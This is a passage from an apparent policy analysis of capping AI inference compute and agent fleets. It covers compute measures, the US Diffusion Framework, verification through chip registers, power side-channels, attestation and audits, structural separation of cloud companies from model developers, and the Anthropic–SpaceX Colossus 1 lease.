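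Osogami's remaining objection in that list is that researchers know much less about how performance grows with inference compute than with training compute. This matters most to a regulator who wants to keep an agent below a given level of ability. An actor-wide cap limits quantity, so it can work without precise knowledge of how inference compute affects performance. But lawmakers still have to choose a number, and estimates of how much labour a given fleet can supply are very uncertain.

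He proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person intervenes, starting with limits that experience has shown to be safe. The limit would apply to the combined actions of agents that work together, though he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

An action limit would help check concentrated power, because a company would need more people as it ran more agents. If agents had to stop for approval after every eight hours of work, five million agents running around the clock would need 15 million approvals a day. If each reviewer handled 200 a day, the company would have to employ 75,000 reviewers. Any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist, but they might also approve everything without reading it.

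### FLOP, chips, tokens or instances

Once a cap applies to an actor, lawmakers need a measure that the actor can't easily satisfy while getting more work done. Every candidate has some weakness:

| Measure | How a firm at the cap could still get more work done |
|---|---|
| Instances | Run each one faster |
| Tokens per day | Use a larger model, whose tokens are worth more |
| FLOP performed | Switch to a more efficient model |
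| Chips held, in H100e | Keep them busier, or choose chips with more memory |

The number of instances is the easiest measure to manipulate, though it seems the most natural measure of a workforce. A firm could halve the number without losing output by running each instance twice as fast. Regulators would also have to decide whether an agent that hands part of its task to three helpers counts as one instance or four.

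Tokens are closer to finished work, but they don't all take the same compute. For the kind of model that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe, the FLOP needed for a token are approximately:

2 × parameters + 2 × layers × attention dimension × context length

The second term covers attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones. A model with 100 billion parameters, 100 layers and an attention dimension of 10,000 would use 200 billion FLOP per token with almost no context and about 720 billion with a context of 262,000 tokens. Many recent models use forms of attention that need less compute, so the real increase may be smaller. A customer asking for a translation and an agent far into a long project could still use very different amounts of compute per token.

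FLOP/s avoids these problems but introduces an ambiguity about speed. Osogami warns that the effective amount of computation is hard to measure in FLOP, and Aguirre's figure of 10^20 FLOP/s shows why. It allows very different fleets depending on whether it refers to the chips' peak speed or to the operations they perform:

| Meaning of 10^20 FLOP/s | H100s at the cap | Digital workers, at 15 per H100e |
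|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers | 51,000 | 0.8 million |
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | 101,000 | 1.5 million |
| Operations performed, at 12% of the 8-bit peak | 420,000 | 6 million |

Precision also complicates comparisons between chips. Keep the Future Human equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which makes a B200 ten times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI counts the closely related GB200 as only 2.5 H100 equivalents. Keep the Future Human is probably giving the two chips' speeds at different precisions. A law that specified a speed without a precision would invite the same confusion.

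American export rules use a measure that largely solves this. Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800 whether it works on 16-bit numbers (989 × 16) or 8-bit numbers (1,979 × 8).

A cap on chips held, measured in TPP or H100e, gives a clear number. It also counts idle chips, which is useful to anyone worried about what a firm could do in an emergency. Its main weakness is that it ignores memory. On the Artificial Analysis benchmark figures, a firm with 100,000 H100e could run about 140,000 agents if its chips were H200s, or 2.3 million if they were GB300s. A regulator could correct for this by giving each chip a second score, based on tests of how many agents it can serve, and updating that score as software improves.

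### The Diffusion Framework as a precedent

The United States has already written a limit on chips held into its regulations. It did so in January 2025 with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the Biden administration's three-tier export rule. White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises its main limits. Eighteen close allies faced no restrictions, and countries of concern remained under much stricter controls. For the countries in between, the rules were:

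- **Ordinary buyers.** Each country could receive the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States.
- **Trusted national companies.** A company that met the security requirements could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years.
- **Trusted companies from allied countries.** Each could place up to 7% of its total AI computing power in any one of these countries.
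- **Small orders.** Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's limit.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that the trusted companies with worldwide permission could keep no more than a quarter of their computing power outside the allied countries and had to keep at least half in the United States. The rule measured the national limit in TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the limit as 790 million, 50,000 times the H100's score. Caputo calls this a yearly limit, but CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a fixed allocation, and the White House mentions no yearly renewal.

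The percentages were shares of the company's own computing power, not the world's, so they did not work like compute share caps, despite the resemblance. The framework restricted where a company kept its chips, but not how many it had. A company with two million H100e could have put 140,000 in any one middle-tier country and 500,000 in all of them together. If it had doubled its fleet, both figures would have doubled.

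BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defined a company's total AI computing power as the combined TPP of the advanced chips owned by the company and all its parents and subsidiaries. That definition is still a useful model for drafting a share cap, which could use almost the same words with the world's total as the denominator. It would also prevent the simplest evasion, which is dividing chips among related companies.

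There is no experience of enforcing the framework, however. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked on 26 August 2026, still contains the 25% limit, so the formal repeal may be incomplete. Critics had objected to the percentages from the start. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* called the result government-mandated scarcity of compute, an objection that would apply at least as strongly to a cap on a company's whole fleet.

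### Owner, cloud, developer or customer

BIS counted the chips a company owned. A limit on AI labour that did the same could count chips against the wrong company. OpenAI rented most of its computing power in 2025, so an ownership rule would have counted those chips against its cloud suppliers and left OpenAI with a small total despite its millions of digital workers.

The framework did restrict some renting. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows that buyers in allied countries had to promise not to rent their chips to companies from elsewhere for training certain advanced models, unless BIS agreed. The promise did not mention inference, so this clause would not have stopped such a company from renting the chips to run millions of copies of an existing advanced model.

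Four parties can each have some control over the same instance. The chip's owner can end the lease, the cloud company can cut off access, the developer sets how the model behaves, and the customer chooses its tasks. Suppose the cap is 500,000 H100e, and a cloud company owns a million and rents 600,000 of them to a developer. If the rule counts ownership, only the cloud company is over the cap. If it counts use, only the developer is over, because the cloud company has just 400,000 left for itself.

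Lawmakers could count each chip against everyone who has substantial control over what it runs. Both companies in the example would then exceed the cap. All companies' shares would add up to more than 100%, which is harmless because the law compares each company with the limit separately. Counting the same chips twice is also realistic, because the cloud company could end the developer's contract and load an open-weight model onto them. The main drawback is that this method would overstate the power of ordinary cloud companies while their long-term leases last. Giving a lower weight to chips the owner can't take back within, say, a year would reduce this problem.

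Caputo suggests a different role for cloud companies, which would watch for customers who use much more inference compute than the model took to train, and report them to a regulator unless the use was authorised or the customer was trusted. The comparison needs a time period because inference compute accumulates. At the 10^25 FLOP per day that Denain and colleagues estimated for OpenAI, inference would equal the training compute of a 10^26 FLOP model after ten days. Every popular service would eventually trigger a report, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on who counted as trusted. Caputo accepts that the rule would also be more intrusive than a training threshold, because cloud companies would have to learn something about what their customers were doing.

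### Whether work for customers should count

The firm with five million instances uses two million of them to answer customers. Lawmakers could leave these out and cap only the other three million, which follow the firm's own instructions.

The case for exempting inference served to customers is that customers decide what those two million instances do. A developer that answers questions for a billion people earns a lot of revenue, but it can't use its customers' instances to run its own research or draft its own lobbying. Counting served inference would also penalise a company for being useful, and it could leave hospitals and schools short of capacity.

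A cap on all of a firm's inference could even fail to reduce the automated labour the firm uses itself. Suppose a developer uses 500,000 H100e to serve customers and 100,000 internally. If the law limited it to 300,000 in total, it could turn away all its customers and triple its internal fleet.

The opposing argument is that the developer may be able to redirect the chips to internal work. They already hold its model, so the switch may require little more than new instructions. If the same developer faced a limit of 100,000 H100e on internal use alone, it could let its served fleet grow to two million. Redirecting 5% of that fleet would double its internal workforce.

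How much this matters depends on the threat. A company that wants a lasting lead in research has to use the extra chips for months, long enough for customers to complain about slow service, revenue to fall, and an inspector to have a chance to notice. Someone trying to seize power might need the chips for only a week, and would hardly obey a limit on internal use while breaking more serious laws. Only a limit set in advance on the chips themselves would reduce the computing power available to such a person.

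The line between customers and the firm itself is hard to draw. The Diffusion Framework required exporters of certain chips to say whether a cluster would be only for one company's internal use or also for outside parties, such as cloud customers. That question works for a cluster with a single purpose, but many developers serve customers and do internal work on the same chips. A subsidiary could also pose as a customer. Some of a developer's internal inference protects the public, such as running the automated monitor that checks the actions of Anthropic's agents. Counting this inference as internal use would give developers a reason to monitor less, but exempting it would give them a reason to describe other work as monitoring.

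Large customers are a bigger problem. If a government rents a million instances to replace its officials, the developer can truthfully record them as served inference, so an exemption for served inference would allow the use that the cap was meant to prevent. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting the instances against the customer that directs them and exempting small users. With an exemption set at the framework's figure of 1,700 chips, a customer could still direct about 25,000 digital workers, so lawmakers would probably want a lower threshold.

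Two limits would work better than a single cap with or without an exemption. A strict limit on directed use would apply to each actor's own work, including work it rents from a developer. A looser limit on the chips an actor controls would include the capacity that serves customers, because the actor might redirect it. The developer in the example could then keep its 500,000 H100e for the public, but it could not triple its internal fleet or build up an unlimited reserve.

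## Checking that a limit on inference is kept

A limit on the chips an actor controls is fairly easy to check, because inspectors need only an inventory and the names of whoever owns and rents the chips. For a limit on directed use, they must also know what the chips were doing. To enforce both, an inspector would have to establish:

1. which AI chips exist and where they are;
2. who directs them;
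3. whether they are training models or running them;
4. how much inference they perform;
5. whether fleets that their operators declare separately are really one.

The order matters, because a perfect record of what the declared chips did is no help with chips that nobody declared.

### Counting the chips

MIRI's proposed agreement limits training, but the chip inventory its inspectors would start with could work equally well for a cap on inference. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100e into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Each country would submit a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, along with the equipment that connects them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips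 would count as working until officials certified that they had been destroyed.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This seems feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. China's emerging supply chain would make tracking harder.

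Analysts could use the register to estimate roughly how many digital workers each country could run at most. At the earlier estimate of 15 digital workers per H100e, a facility with 100,000 H100e could run about 1.5 million if it did nothing else. Analysts could refine this using the chip types, since chips with more memory can run more digital workers. But the draft doesn't include owners or tenants in the register, so lawmakers adapting it to a cap on companies would have to add both.

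The main weakness is undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues expect this problem to grow as sites get smaller:

| Size of site | How hard it is to find | Digital workers, at 15 per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Hard to hide | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 H100e | Intelligence services can probably find it | 150,000 |
| 1,000 H100e | Unclear | 15,000 |
| Under 100 H100e | May be quite difficult to find | Under 1,500 |

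A frontier developer could hardly hide its fleet of AI chips, but inspectors might miss the equivalent of about 3,300 H100s that a government would need to replace 50,000 office staff.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest looking for hidden sites with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, and checks of building plans for concealed rooms, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspections. They concede that these methods might miss well-hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips because searching for rogue data centres looks difficult. An inspector would then notice chips that a manufacturer had sold but that were missing from every register. Inspectors can also check power use. At the earlier figure of 1,450 watts per H100, 100,000 of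 them should draw about 145 megawatts, so a site that declared that many but drew 200 megawatts would need to explain the difference.

MIRI's draft would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence data centres. Countries might not sign without this concession, but a government's most worrying fleet could well be in one of those buildings.

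### Finding out who directs them

Cloud companies and developers already know a lot about their customers. Ansari reviewed the documentation of four services that sell access to models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) and found that all four identify the account behind each request and keep traceable records.

An account name does not show who ultimately controls the work. "Know your customer" rules require banks to find out who controls an account, and Egan and Heim have proposed similar rules for cloud customers who develop advanced AI. Ansari points out that such checks are easier for training, where a few large customers run long jobs, than for inference, which consists of a great many small requests, many of them written by programs. A cap could avoid most of this difficulty by applying only to very large users. If the limit were several thousand H100e, a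 provider could investigate only the few customers whose usage came near it.

Those investigations would have to reveal when several accounts belong to one customer. An inspector might notice that the accounts share an owner or payer, or that their usage rises and falls together. Providers would also have to keep records covering the whole period of the limit. OpenAI, for example, keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, so a regulator enforcing an annual limit would need providers to store separate usage totals for longer.

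Customer records don't cover a developer's own agents, so inspectors would depend on the developer's records of which teams and products used which chips. They could compare those records with customer usage. If a developer declared that it used 500,000 H100e to serve customers, but paid and free usage required only 300,000, it would have to account for the other 200,000.

### Telling training from inference

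If the law treats training and inference differently, inspectors must be able to tell them apart, and measuring the chips' electricity use can help. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on previously unseen models. Training stood out mainly because power use dips when the chip updates the model's weights, a step limited by memory speed.

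*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) showed that the chip's own sensors can also reveal training. But the operator controls the software that reads those sensors and could falsify the readings. An external probe avoids this problem but requires physical access and probably a permanent inspection presence. Both studies also tested operators who tried to disguise training. Detection remained high in most cases but fell considerably for some disguises that the software had not been trained to recognise. Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the loss with an additional test.

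Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried another approach, which needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records what the declared work looks like and treats any departure from it as suspicious. On one H200 running a very small model, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training.

A monitor that relies on reference recordings can fail in two ways if the recordings are faulty. In a loud failure, it raises constant alarms during permitted work, so the inspector knows something is wrong. In a silent failure, it raises no alarms at all, which looks the same as perfect compliance. An inspector can expose some silent failures by running a known training job and checking that the monitor raises an alarm, but Kimpson found that this test doesn't reveal all of them.

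False alarms would be a problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. One event is too few to establish a rate. But if every chip in a fleet of 100,000 had its own monitor and behaved the same way, inspectors would receive about 270,000 false alarms a day. They would need a far more reliable monitor or have to look only for patterns across many chips.

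All three studies looked for training that an operator was passing off as something else. A firm under a cap on inference alone would instead want to pass inference off as training. Methods that work well against disguised training won't necessarily work well against disguised inference.

### Reinforcement learning and a cap on all chips

Even with perfect instruments, it would be unclear how to classify reinforcement learning. The model's attempts at its tasks are technically inference, and Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that only the later update to its weights would show up clearly as training. If the attempts and the updates ran on different chips, a probe on the chips running the attempts would detect only inference.

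The purpose of the work can be equally ambiguous. If an agent fixes a bug in its developer's software, and the developer later uses the record of that fix to train its next model, the computation behind the fix was both useful labour and a step in training.

Suppose a firm has a million H100e. It uses 600,000 to serve customers and run its own agents, 300,000 to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, and 100,000 to update weights. If inference is capped at 700,000 H100e, the firm is over the limit if the attempts count as inference (900,000) and under it if they count as training (600,000). Under a cap on all chips held, the firm's total would be a million either way.

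In an earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari warned that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. A cap on all chips makes the third step of the inspection unnecessary. It also restricts training, but it spares lawmakers a dispute that better measurement can't resolve.

### Measuring how much they run

Billing systems already collect much of the data needed to measure customers' use. All four services in Ansari's review count the tokens in each request, and they list hidden reasoning and reused text separately. A regulator could compare a provider's declared total with its invoices. But a developer's internal use isn't invoiced, so nobody outside the company has a reason to keep a second count.

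A meter inside the chip could fill this gap by counting operations and signing the total. Hardware could also enforce a limit directly. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list tamper-proof caps on FLOP and "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it holds a valid permit. The paper advocates a way to halt large training runs, and it acknowledges that some of the hardware mechanisms are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and in November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Until such hardware exists, they would rely on inspectors and cameras at the site and have operators switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

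Attestation checks what a chip runs by having a protected part of the hardware sign a statement identifying the loaded software and model. Nvidia's H100 and B200 have protected computing features of this kind, but Ansari found that none of the four services offers attested inference through its ordinary interface. Attestation would also work only for chips that inspectors know about. If a declared chip's signed records showed it idle while it was drawing a lot of power, an inspector would have good reason to investigate.

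Inspectors could also take a sample of declared jobs and run them again. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, worked out when such audits deter cheating in a proposed marketplace for inference. Lin works for an AI company and the paper promotes a marketplace that already has an early version online, so the analysis isn't disinterested. Its central condition is simple, though:

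p × d × F ≥ g

A penalty deters cheating when p × d × F is at least g, where p is the chance that an auditor checks a job, d is the chance that the check detects cheating, F is what the cheat would forfeit, and g is what the cheat gains. If auditors check one job in a thousand and detect 90% of the cheating in the jobs they check, the penalty must be at least 1,111 times the gain. A penalty that large might deter a company that wants profit, but it would do little to deter someone who expected to control the courts that would enforce it.

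Checking an answer takes about as much compute as producing it. Honest runs on different hardware can also give different results, so auditors could make false accusations. If 5% of a firm's entries were false and auditors could recognise every one, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the test also wrongly flagged 1% of honest entries, the same 60 checks would have a 45% chance of casting suspicion on an honest firm.

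An auditor who checks a sample of jobs can't select one that is missing from the records. In Lin and Zhang's marketplace, the customer and the machine's owner both keep a signed description of each job, so either could show that a job was missing from the records. But when a developer runs agents for itself, no customer holds a second copy.

### Recognising one fleet in several places

Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so Scher and colleagues would let inspectors require slower connections, so that a cluster could run models but not train them. This would not limit inference, because a company's agents could work on the same project from several sites while exchanging little more than text and files.

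Inspectors looking for a divided fleet would learn more from ownership records, contracts and shared projects than from cables. Two subsidiaries whose agents take tasks from the same list and add code to the same program are probably running one fleet. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators can detect training split between providers if they can classify the work at each one. Classification helps much less with inference, because the work at each site is legal and only the combined total breaks the limit.

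The providers' present records don't solve this because, as Ansari notes, they show which region accepted a request, not which chips processed it. Many small deployments could also use as much computation in total as one large one without attracting attention. Lin and Zhang's design would combine idle graphics processors in homes and offices, leaving inspectors no data centre to visit. Inspectors could still examine the gateway, which matches customers with machines and would have a record of each large buyer.

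### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates twenty ways of governing inference on a four-point scale. Fifteen could build on technology already in commercial use, which companies developed mostly for billing, security and customer service. Two should be ready in two or three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. A regulator could require companies to use the existing technology fairly soon, but would still need a way to make sure they didn't falsify the records.

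Ansari also rates each method against different adversaries. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a customer with few resources. Against a highly capable state that deploys the models itself, seventeen are inadequate and the other three offer only partial protection. The main reason is that most of the methods depend on a cooperative platform, while a state can run models on its own equipment. The table shows the ratings for the methods closest to an inspector's tasks.

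| Method | Readiness | Against a highly capable state deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts for each request | Technical basis in use | Inadequate |
| Account identity and request records | Technical basis in use | Inadequate |
| Records of where requests went | Technical basis in use | Inadequate |
| Limits on each customer's rate of use | Technical basis in use | Partial |
| Attested inference in secure hardware | Two to three years | Partial |
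| Cryptographic proof of each inference | Five to ten years | Inadequate |
| Energy metering for each request | Speculative | Inadequate |

Even for deployers of medium capability, Ansari considers only two methods adequate: attested inference and signatures on the actions that agents take with tools. Neither method measures the size of a fleet.

These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen methods, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious about the other two. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.74 out of a possible 1, or 0.53 without the partial credit. This is reasonable agreement, but on a very small sample. The check covered only readiness, so it doesn't support the ratings against adversaries, though the reason for the low scores against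 states is convincing on its own.

A state that refuses inspectors can defeat almost any method that relies on its own records. Other governments would then have to rely on intelligence, supply-chain data and whistleblowers, whom MIRI's draft protects for this purpose. But a fleet of AIs that replaces officials or engineers also leaves fewer people who could report it, so there may be fewer whistleblowers when the danger is greater.

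### How much inspectors would have to read

Counting chips exposes commercial and sometimes military secrets, but not what anyone asked a model. Usage totals reveal more, because they show which organisations depend on AI and how heavily. Reading queries is much more intrusive. People ask AI models about illnesses, legal trouble and relationships, and companies give them confidential documents.

Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance and considers it unresolved whether existing privacy law would allow monitoring in the detail that enforcement needs. Monitoring is also a particular danger when the cap is meant to prevent concentrated power, because a government able to read everyone's queries to enforce the cap would gain one of the powers the cap was supposed to deny it.

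Some of this intrusion is avoidable. Secure hardware could in principle confirm which model ran without revealing the conversation, though no law yet requires providers to offer such proof in a form that protects privacy. In Lin and Zhang's design, the public record contains no prompts or answers. The service restricts access to the original input and deletes it once the period for challenging the job ends. But an auditor who reruns a job still needs to use the input, and someone may have to read it if the result is disputed.

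Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to need more invasive measures than controls on training, but they are discussing checks for dangerous work. A cap on quantity doesn't require inspectors to judge what the work is, so they could enforce a limit on chips without seeing any queries. Each exemption for a type of work brings back some of the intrusion. If the law exempted safety monitoring, for example, someone would have to check that the exempt instances were really doing monitoring.

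## What splitting chips, cloud and models does to inference capacity

To enforce a cap, inspectors have to count chips and find out who uses them. Structural separation, which bars a firm from operating in two layers of the industry, is easier to check because inspectors mainly need to know which businesses a firm owns. But it doesn't limit the number of chips, so its effect on a fleet is less obvious.

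Suppose an integrated firm, one that both owns a cloud business and develops models, runs its models on a block of 100,000 H100e. At the earlier ratio of 15 digital workers per H100e, the block can run about 1.5 million digital workers. A new law then forces the firm to split, and the developer rents the same block from the cloud company.

| | Before separation | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | The integrated firm | An independent cloud company |
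| Who directs the instances | The firm's model division | The same people, now at a separate developer |
| Who can cut them off | The firm's own management | The cloud company, within the terms of the lease |
| Digital workers | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |

After the split, the developer can still use as many AI workers as before. But an outside company can now switch them off, and the developer no longer has first claim on the cloud company's other chips.

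### The case for separating cloud from models

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman cite the Hepburn Act of 1906 as a precedent for separating cloud companies from model development. The act barred American railroads from carrying commodities from any company in which they had a stake, so that they would serve all shippers equally. A cloud company that developed no models would likewise sell computing power to every developer, as a utility sells electricity.

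An integrated firm can hurt rival developers through its prices. Suppose an hour of chip time costs the firm $2 to provide, and it charges outside developers $3. If its own model division sells an hour's worth of output for $2.90, the firm makes 90 cents, while a rival matching that price loses 10 cents. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a price squeeze and doubt that antitrust law would stop it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint by rival internet providers against AT&T because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them at wholesale.

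A chip shortage probably concentrates power further, because an integrated firm can serve its own developers first and keep growing its fleet while its rivals wait. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues that large technology companies have the means and the motivation to pick winners in the AI market. Separation removes the motivation, but the cloud company still has the means because it decides who gets its chips.

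Separation is also simpler to enforce than the main alternative, a nondiscrimination rule, which lets a firm own both layers if it treats outside developers as it treats its own. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a regulator enforcing such a rule would have to audit the firm's conduct or wait for complaints from developers, who may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on.

Separation could take several forms, as AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* explains:

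- Cloud companies could not compete in the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on.
- Large technology companies would have to sell their cloud businesses.
- Foundation model developers could not enter other markets related to AI.
- Chip designers could not invest in AI developers.

The ban on chip designers' investments in AI developers could change how fast each developer adds chips, but not who controls the chips already in data centres. According to Narechania and Sitaraman, TSMC has given Apple priority over other customers during shortages. A chip designer that owned part of one developer would also have a reason to serve that developer first.

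### What integration saves

Firms also integrate because it makes them more efficient. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, worry that integrated firms will shut out rivals, but they also list several benefits of integration that separation would remove.

The first is that customers of an integrated company pay one markup instead of two. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of a model's output at price P, and the computing for each unit costs 20. A monopolist that owns both the cloud and the model makes the most profit by charging 60 and selling 40 units. If one monopolist owns the cloud and another develops the model, the cloud company charges the developer 60 per unit, and the developer charges customers 80, who buy only 20 units.

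Real cloud companies face some competition, so the loss should be smaller. Narechania and Sitaraman mention cloud margins of about 30%. At that margin, the cloud company in the example would charge about 29 and the developer about 64, and sales would fall by 11% instead of by half. Fleets might then be slightly smaller, but mostly because AI would cost more for everyone.

Integration also protects firms that invest in equipment suited to one partner. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. If Google DeepMind had adapted its software to TPUs and then had to rent them from an independent Google Cloud, Google Cloud could raise the price at each renewal because switching would be slow and expensive. A long lease would solve this problem, but it would also keep Google Cloud from cutting off a customer that misused the chips.

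Korinek and Vipra add that integrated firms may have lower transaction costs and better control over quality. They also show that a contract can have some of the same effects as a merger. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI while developing competing models. A law that restricted only ownership would permit such a contract.

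History provides limited evidence for separation. Corrigan describes the 1956 settlement that barred AT&T from industries outside telecommunications and made it license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Follow-on innovation in other fields rose by 15%, but economists attribute this to the patents, so it is little evidence of the ban's effect. AT&T's monopoly profits had also helped pay for the Bell Labs research behind many of the patented inventions.

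### Compute owned and compute used

Separation would affect today's AI developers very differently, because some own their chips and others rent them. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each developer used at the end of 2025 with the ownership figures in its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Developer | H100e used (90% interval) | Who owned the chips |
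|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | Almost entirely its cloud suppliers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) | Google, which owned about 5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) | Almost entirely its cloud suppliers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64 million) | Mostly Meta, which owned about 2.3 million |
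| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70 million) | Mostly the company itself |

Google owned 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world's AI compute. That total includes chips that had left the factory but may not have been running yet. If installation took three months, about 4 million H100e were in operation. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs Gemini models for companies. The rest supports DeepMind and other internal work, such as recommendation systems.

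Separation would change Google a great deal. DeepMind could start by renting the same 1.58 million H100e it uses now, but Google's management could no longer expand DeepMind's fleet by taking chips from cloud customers or other divisions. Today, giving DeepMind every chip Google owns would expand that fleet to between 2.5 and 3.2 times its current size. An independent DeepMind would have to outbid other customers for the extra capacity. For anyone worried about a sudden seizure of power, removing this reserve may be the greatest benefit of separation. But the new cloud company would still own a quarter of the world's compute.

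A rule that broke up Google, the largest owner of chips, would leave the largest users, OpenAI and Anthropic, with the fleets they rent. It might even help them expand, since Google's cloud would no longer have its own model developer to favour.

The definition of a cloud company also matters. Meta uses most of its chips for its own products and AI lab. If the law applied only to firms that rent out computers, Meta might be able to keep both its chips and its models. Google could try to avoid the law in the same way by closing its cloud business and keeping the data centres. Its customers would lose access to the chips and DeepMind could gain it, which is the opposite of what lawmakers intended. To prevent this, the law could require firms to sell their cloud businesses, as in one of AI Now's proposals, or forbid AI developers from owning large data centres.

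### Colossus 1 gets a new user

One company can also take over the use of another's large fleet without a law requiring it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, used the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its Grok models. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over the site's entire capacity, while SpaceX kept ownership of the chips. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 276,000 H100e and assumes that Anthropic was using it by 1 June, less than four weeks after the announcement.

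Anthropic needed chips quickly. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when it had planned for tenfold growth. SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it was training its models elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the site's mix of chip types was unsuitable for training Grok and that Anthropic was using it for inference.

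At 15 digital workers per H100e, Colossus 1 could run about 4.1 million digital workers. Its capacity equaled 23% of what Anthropic had used at the end of 2025 and 45% of what SpaceXAI had used. A regulator who tracked only ownership would not have seen that Colossus 1 had a new user. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, inspectors would receive an updated chip register at least every 90 days, but even they might have learned about the new user two months late.

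Anthropic's control over the chips is also temporary. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms the two companies disclosed to American securities regulators. In June, the agreements covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2 nearby, for $1.25 billion a month. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements by giving 90 days' notice.

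By October, the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, and Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion in total. Neither company can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement or before March under the other. The 90-day clause then applies again, so SpaceX could take back the first part of the capacity in early April.

SpaceX has told regulators that it could easily rent the chips to someone else or use them for its own models. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* interpreted the short commitment in May as a way for SpaceX to take back the chips if Grok needed them.

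SpaceX still has the conflict of interest that separation would remove. Its prospectus describes training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting capacity to other companies (quoted in Willison 2026). Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* notes that SpaceX also acknowledges having to balance its own needs against its customer's. Under a separation law, SpaceX would have to give up either Grok or its cloud business. If it gave up the cloud business but was allowed to keep the chips, Anthropic would lose part of its fleet to a competitor.

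### How a landlord can limit a tenant

An independent cloud company can refuse to serve a developer, meter its use, or limit how many chips it gets. An integrated firm could do the same to its own model division but would have little reason to.

A compute provider's refusal to serve a developer works best when the developer can't rent chips elsewhere. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under the SpaceX contract, so it could load the same models onto other chips if it found some. It also rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. If a developer rented equal shares from five companies, one refusal would stop a fifth of its instances. Replacing them might take months during a shortage, but the rest would keep running.

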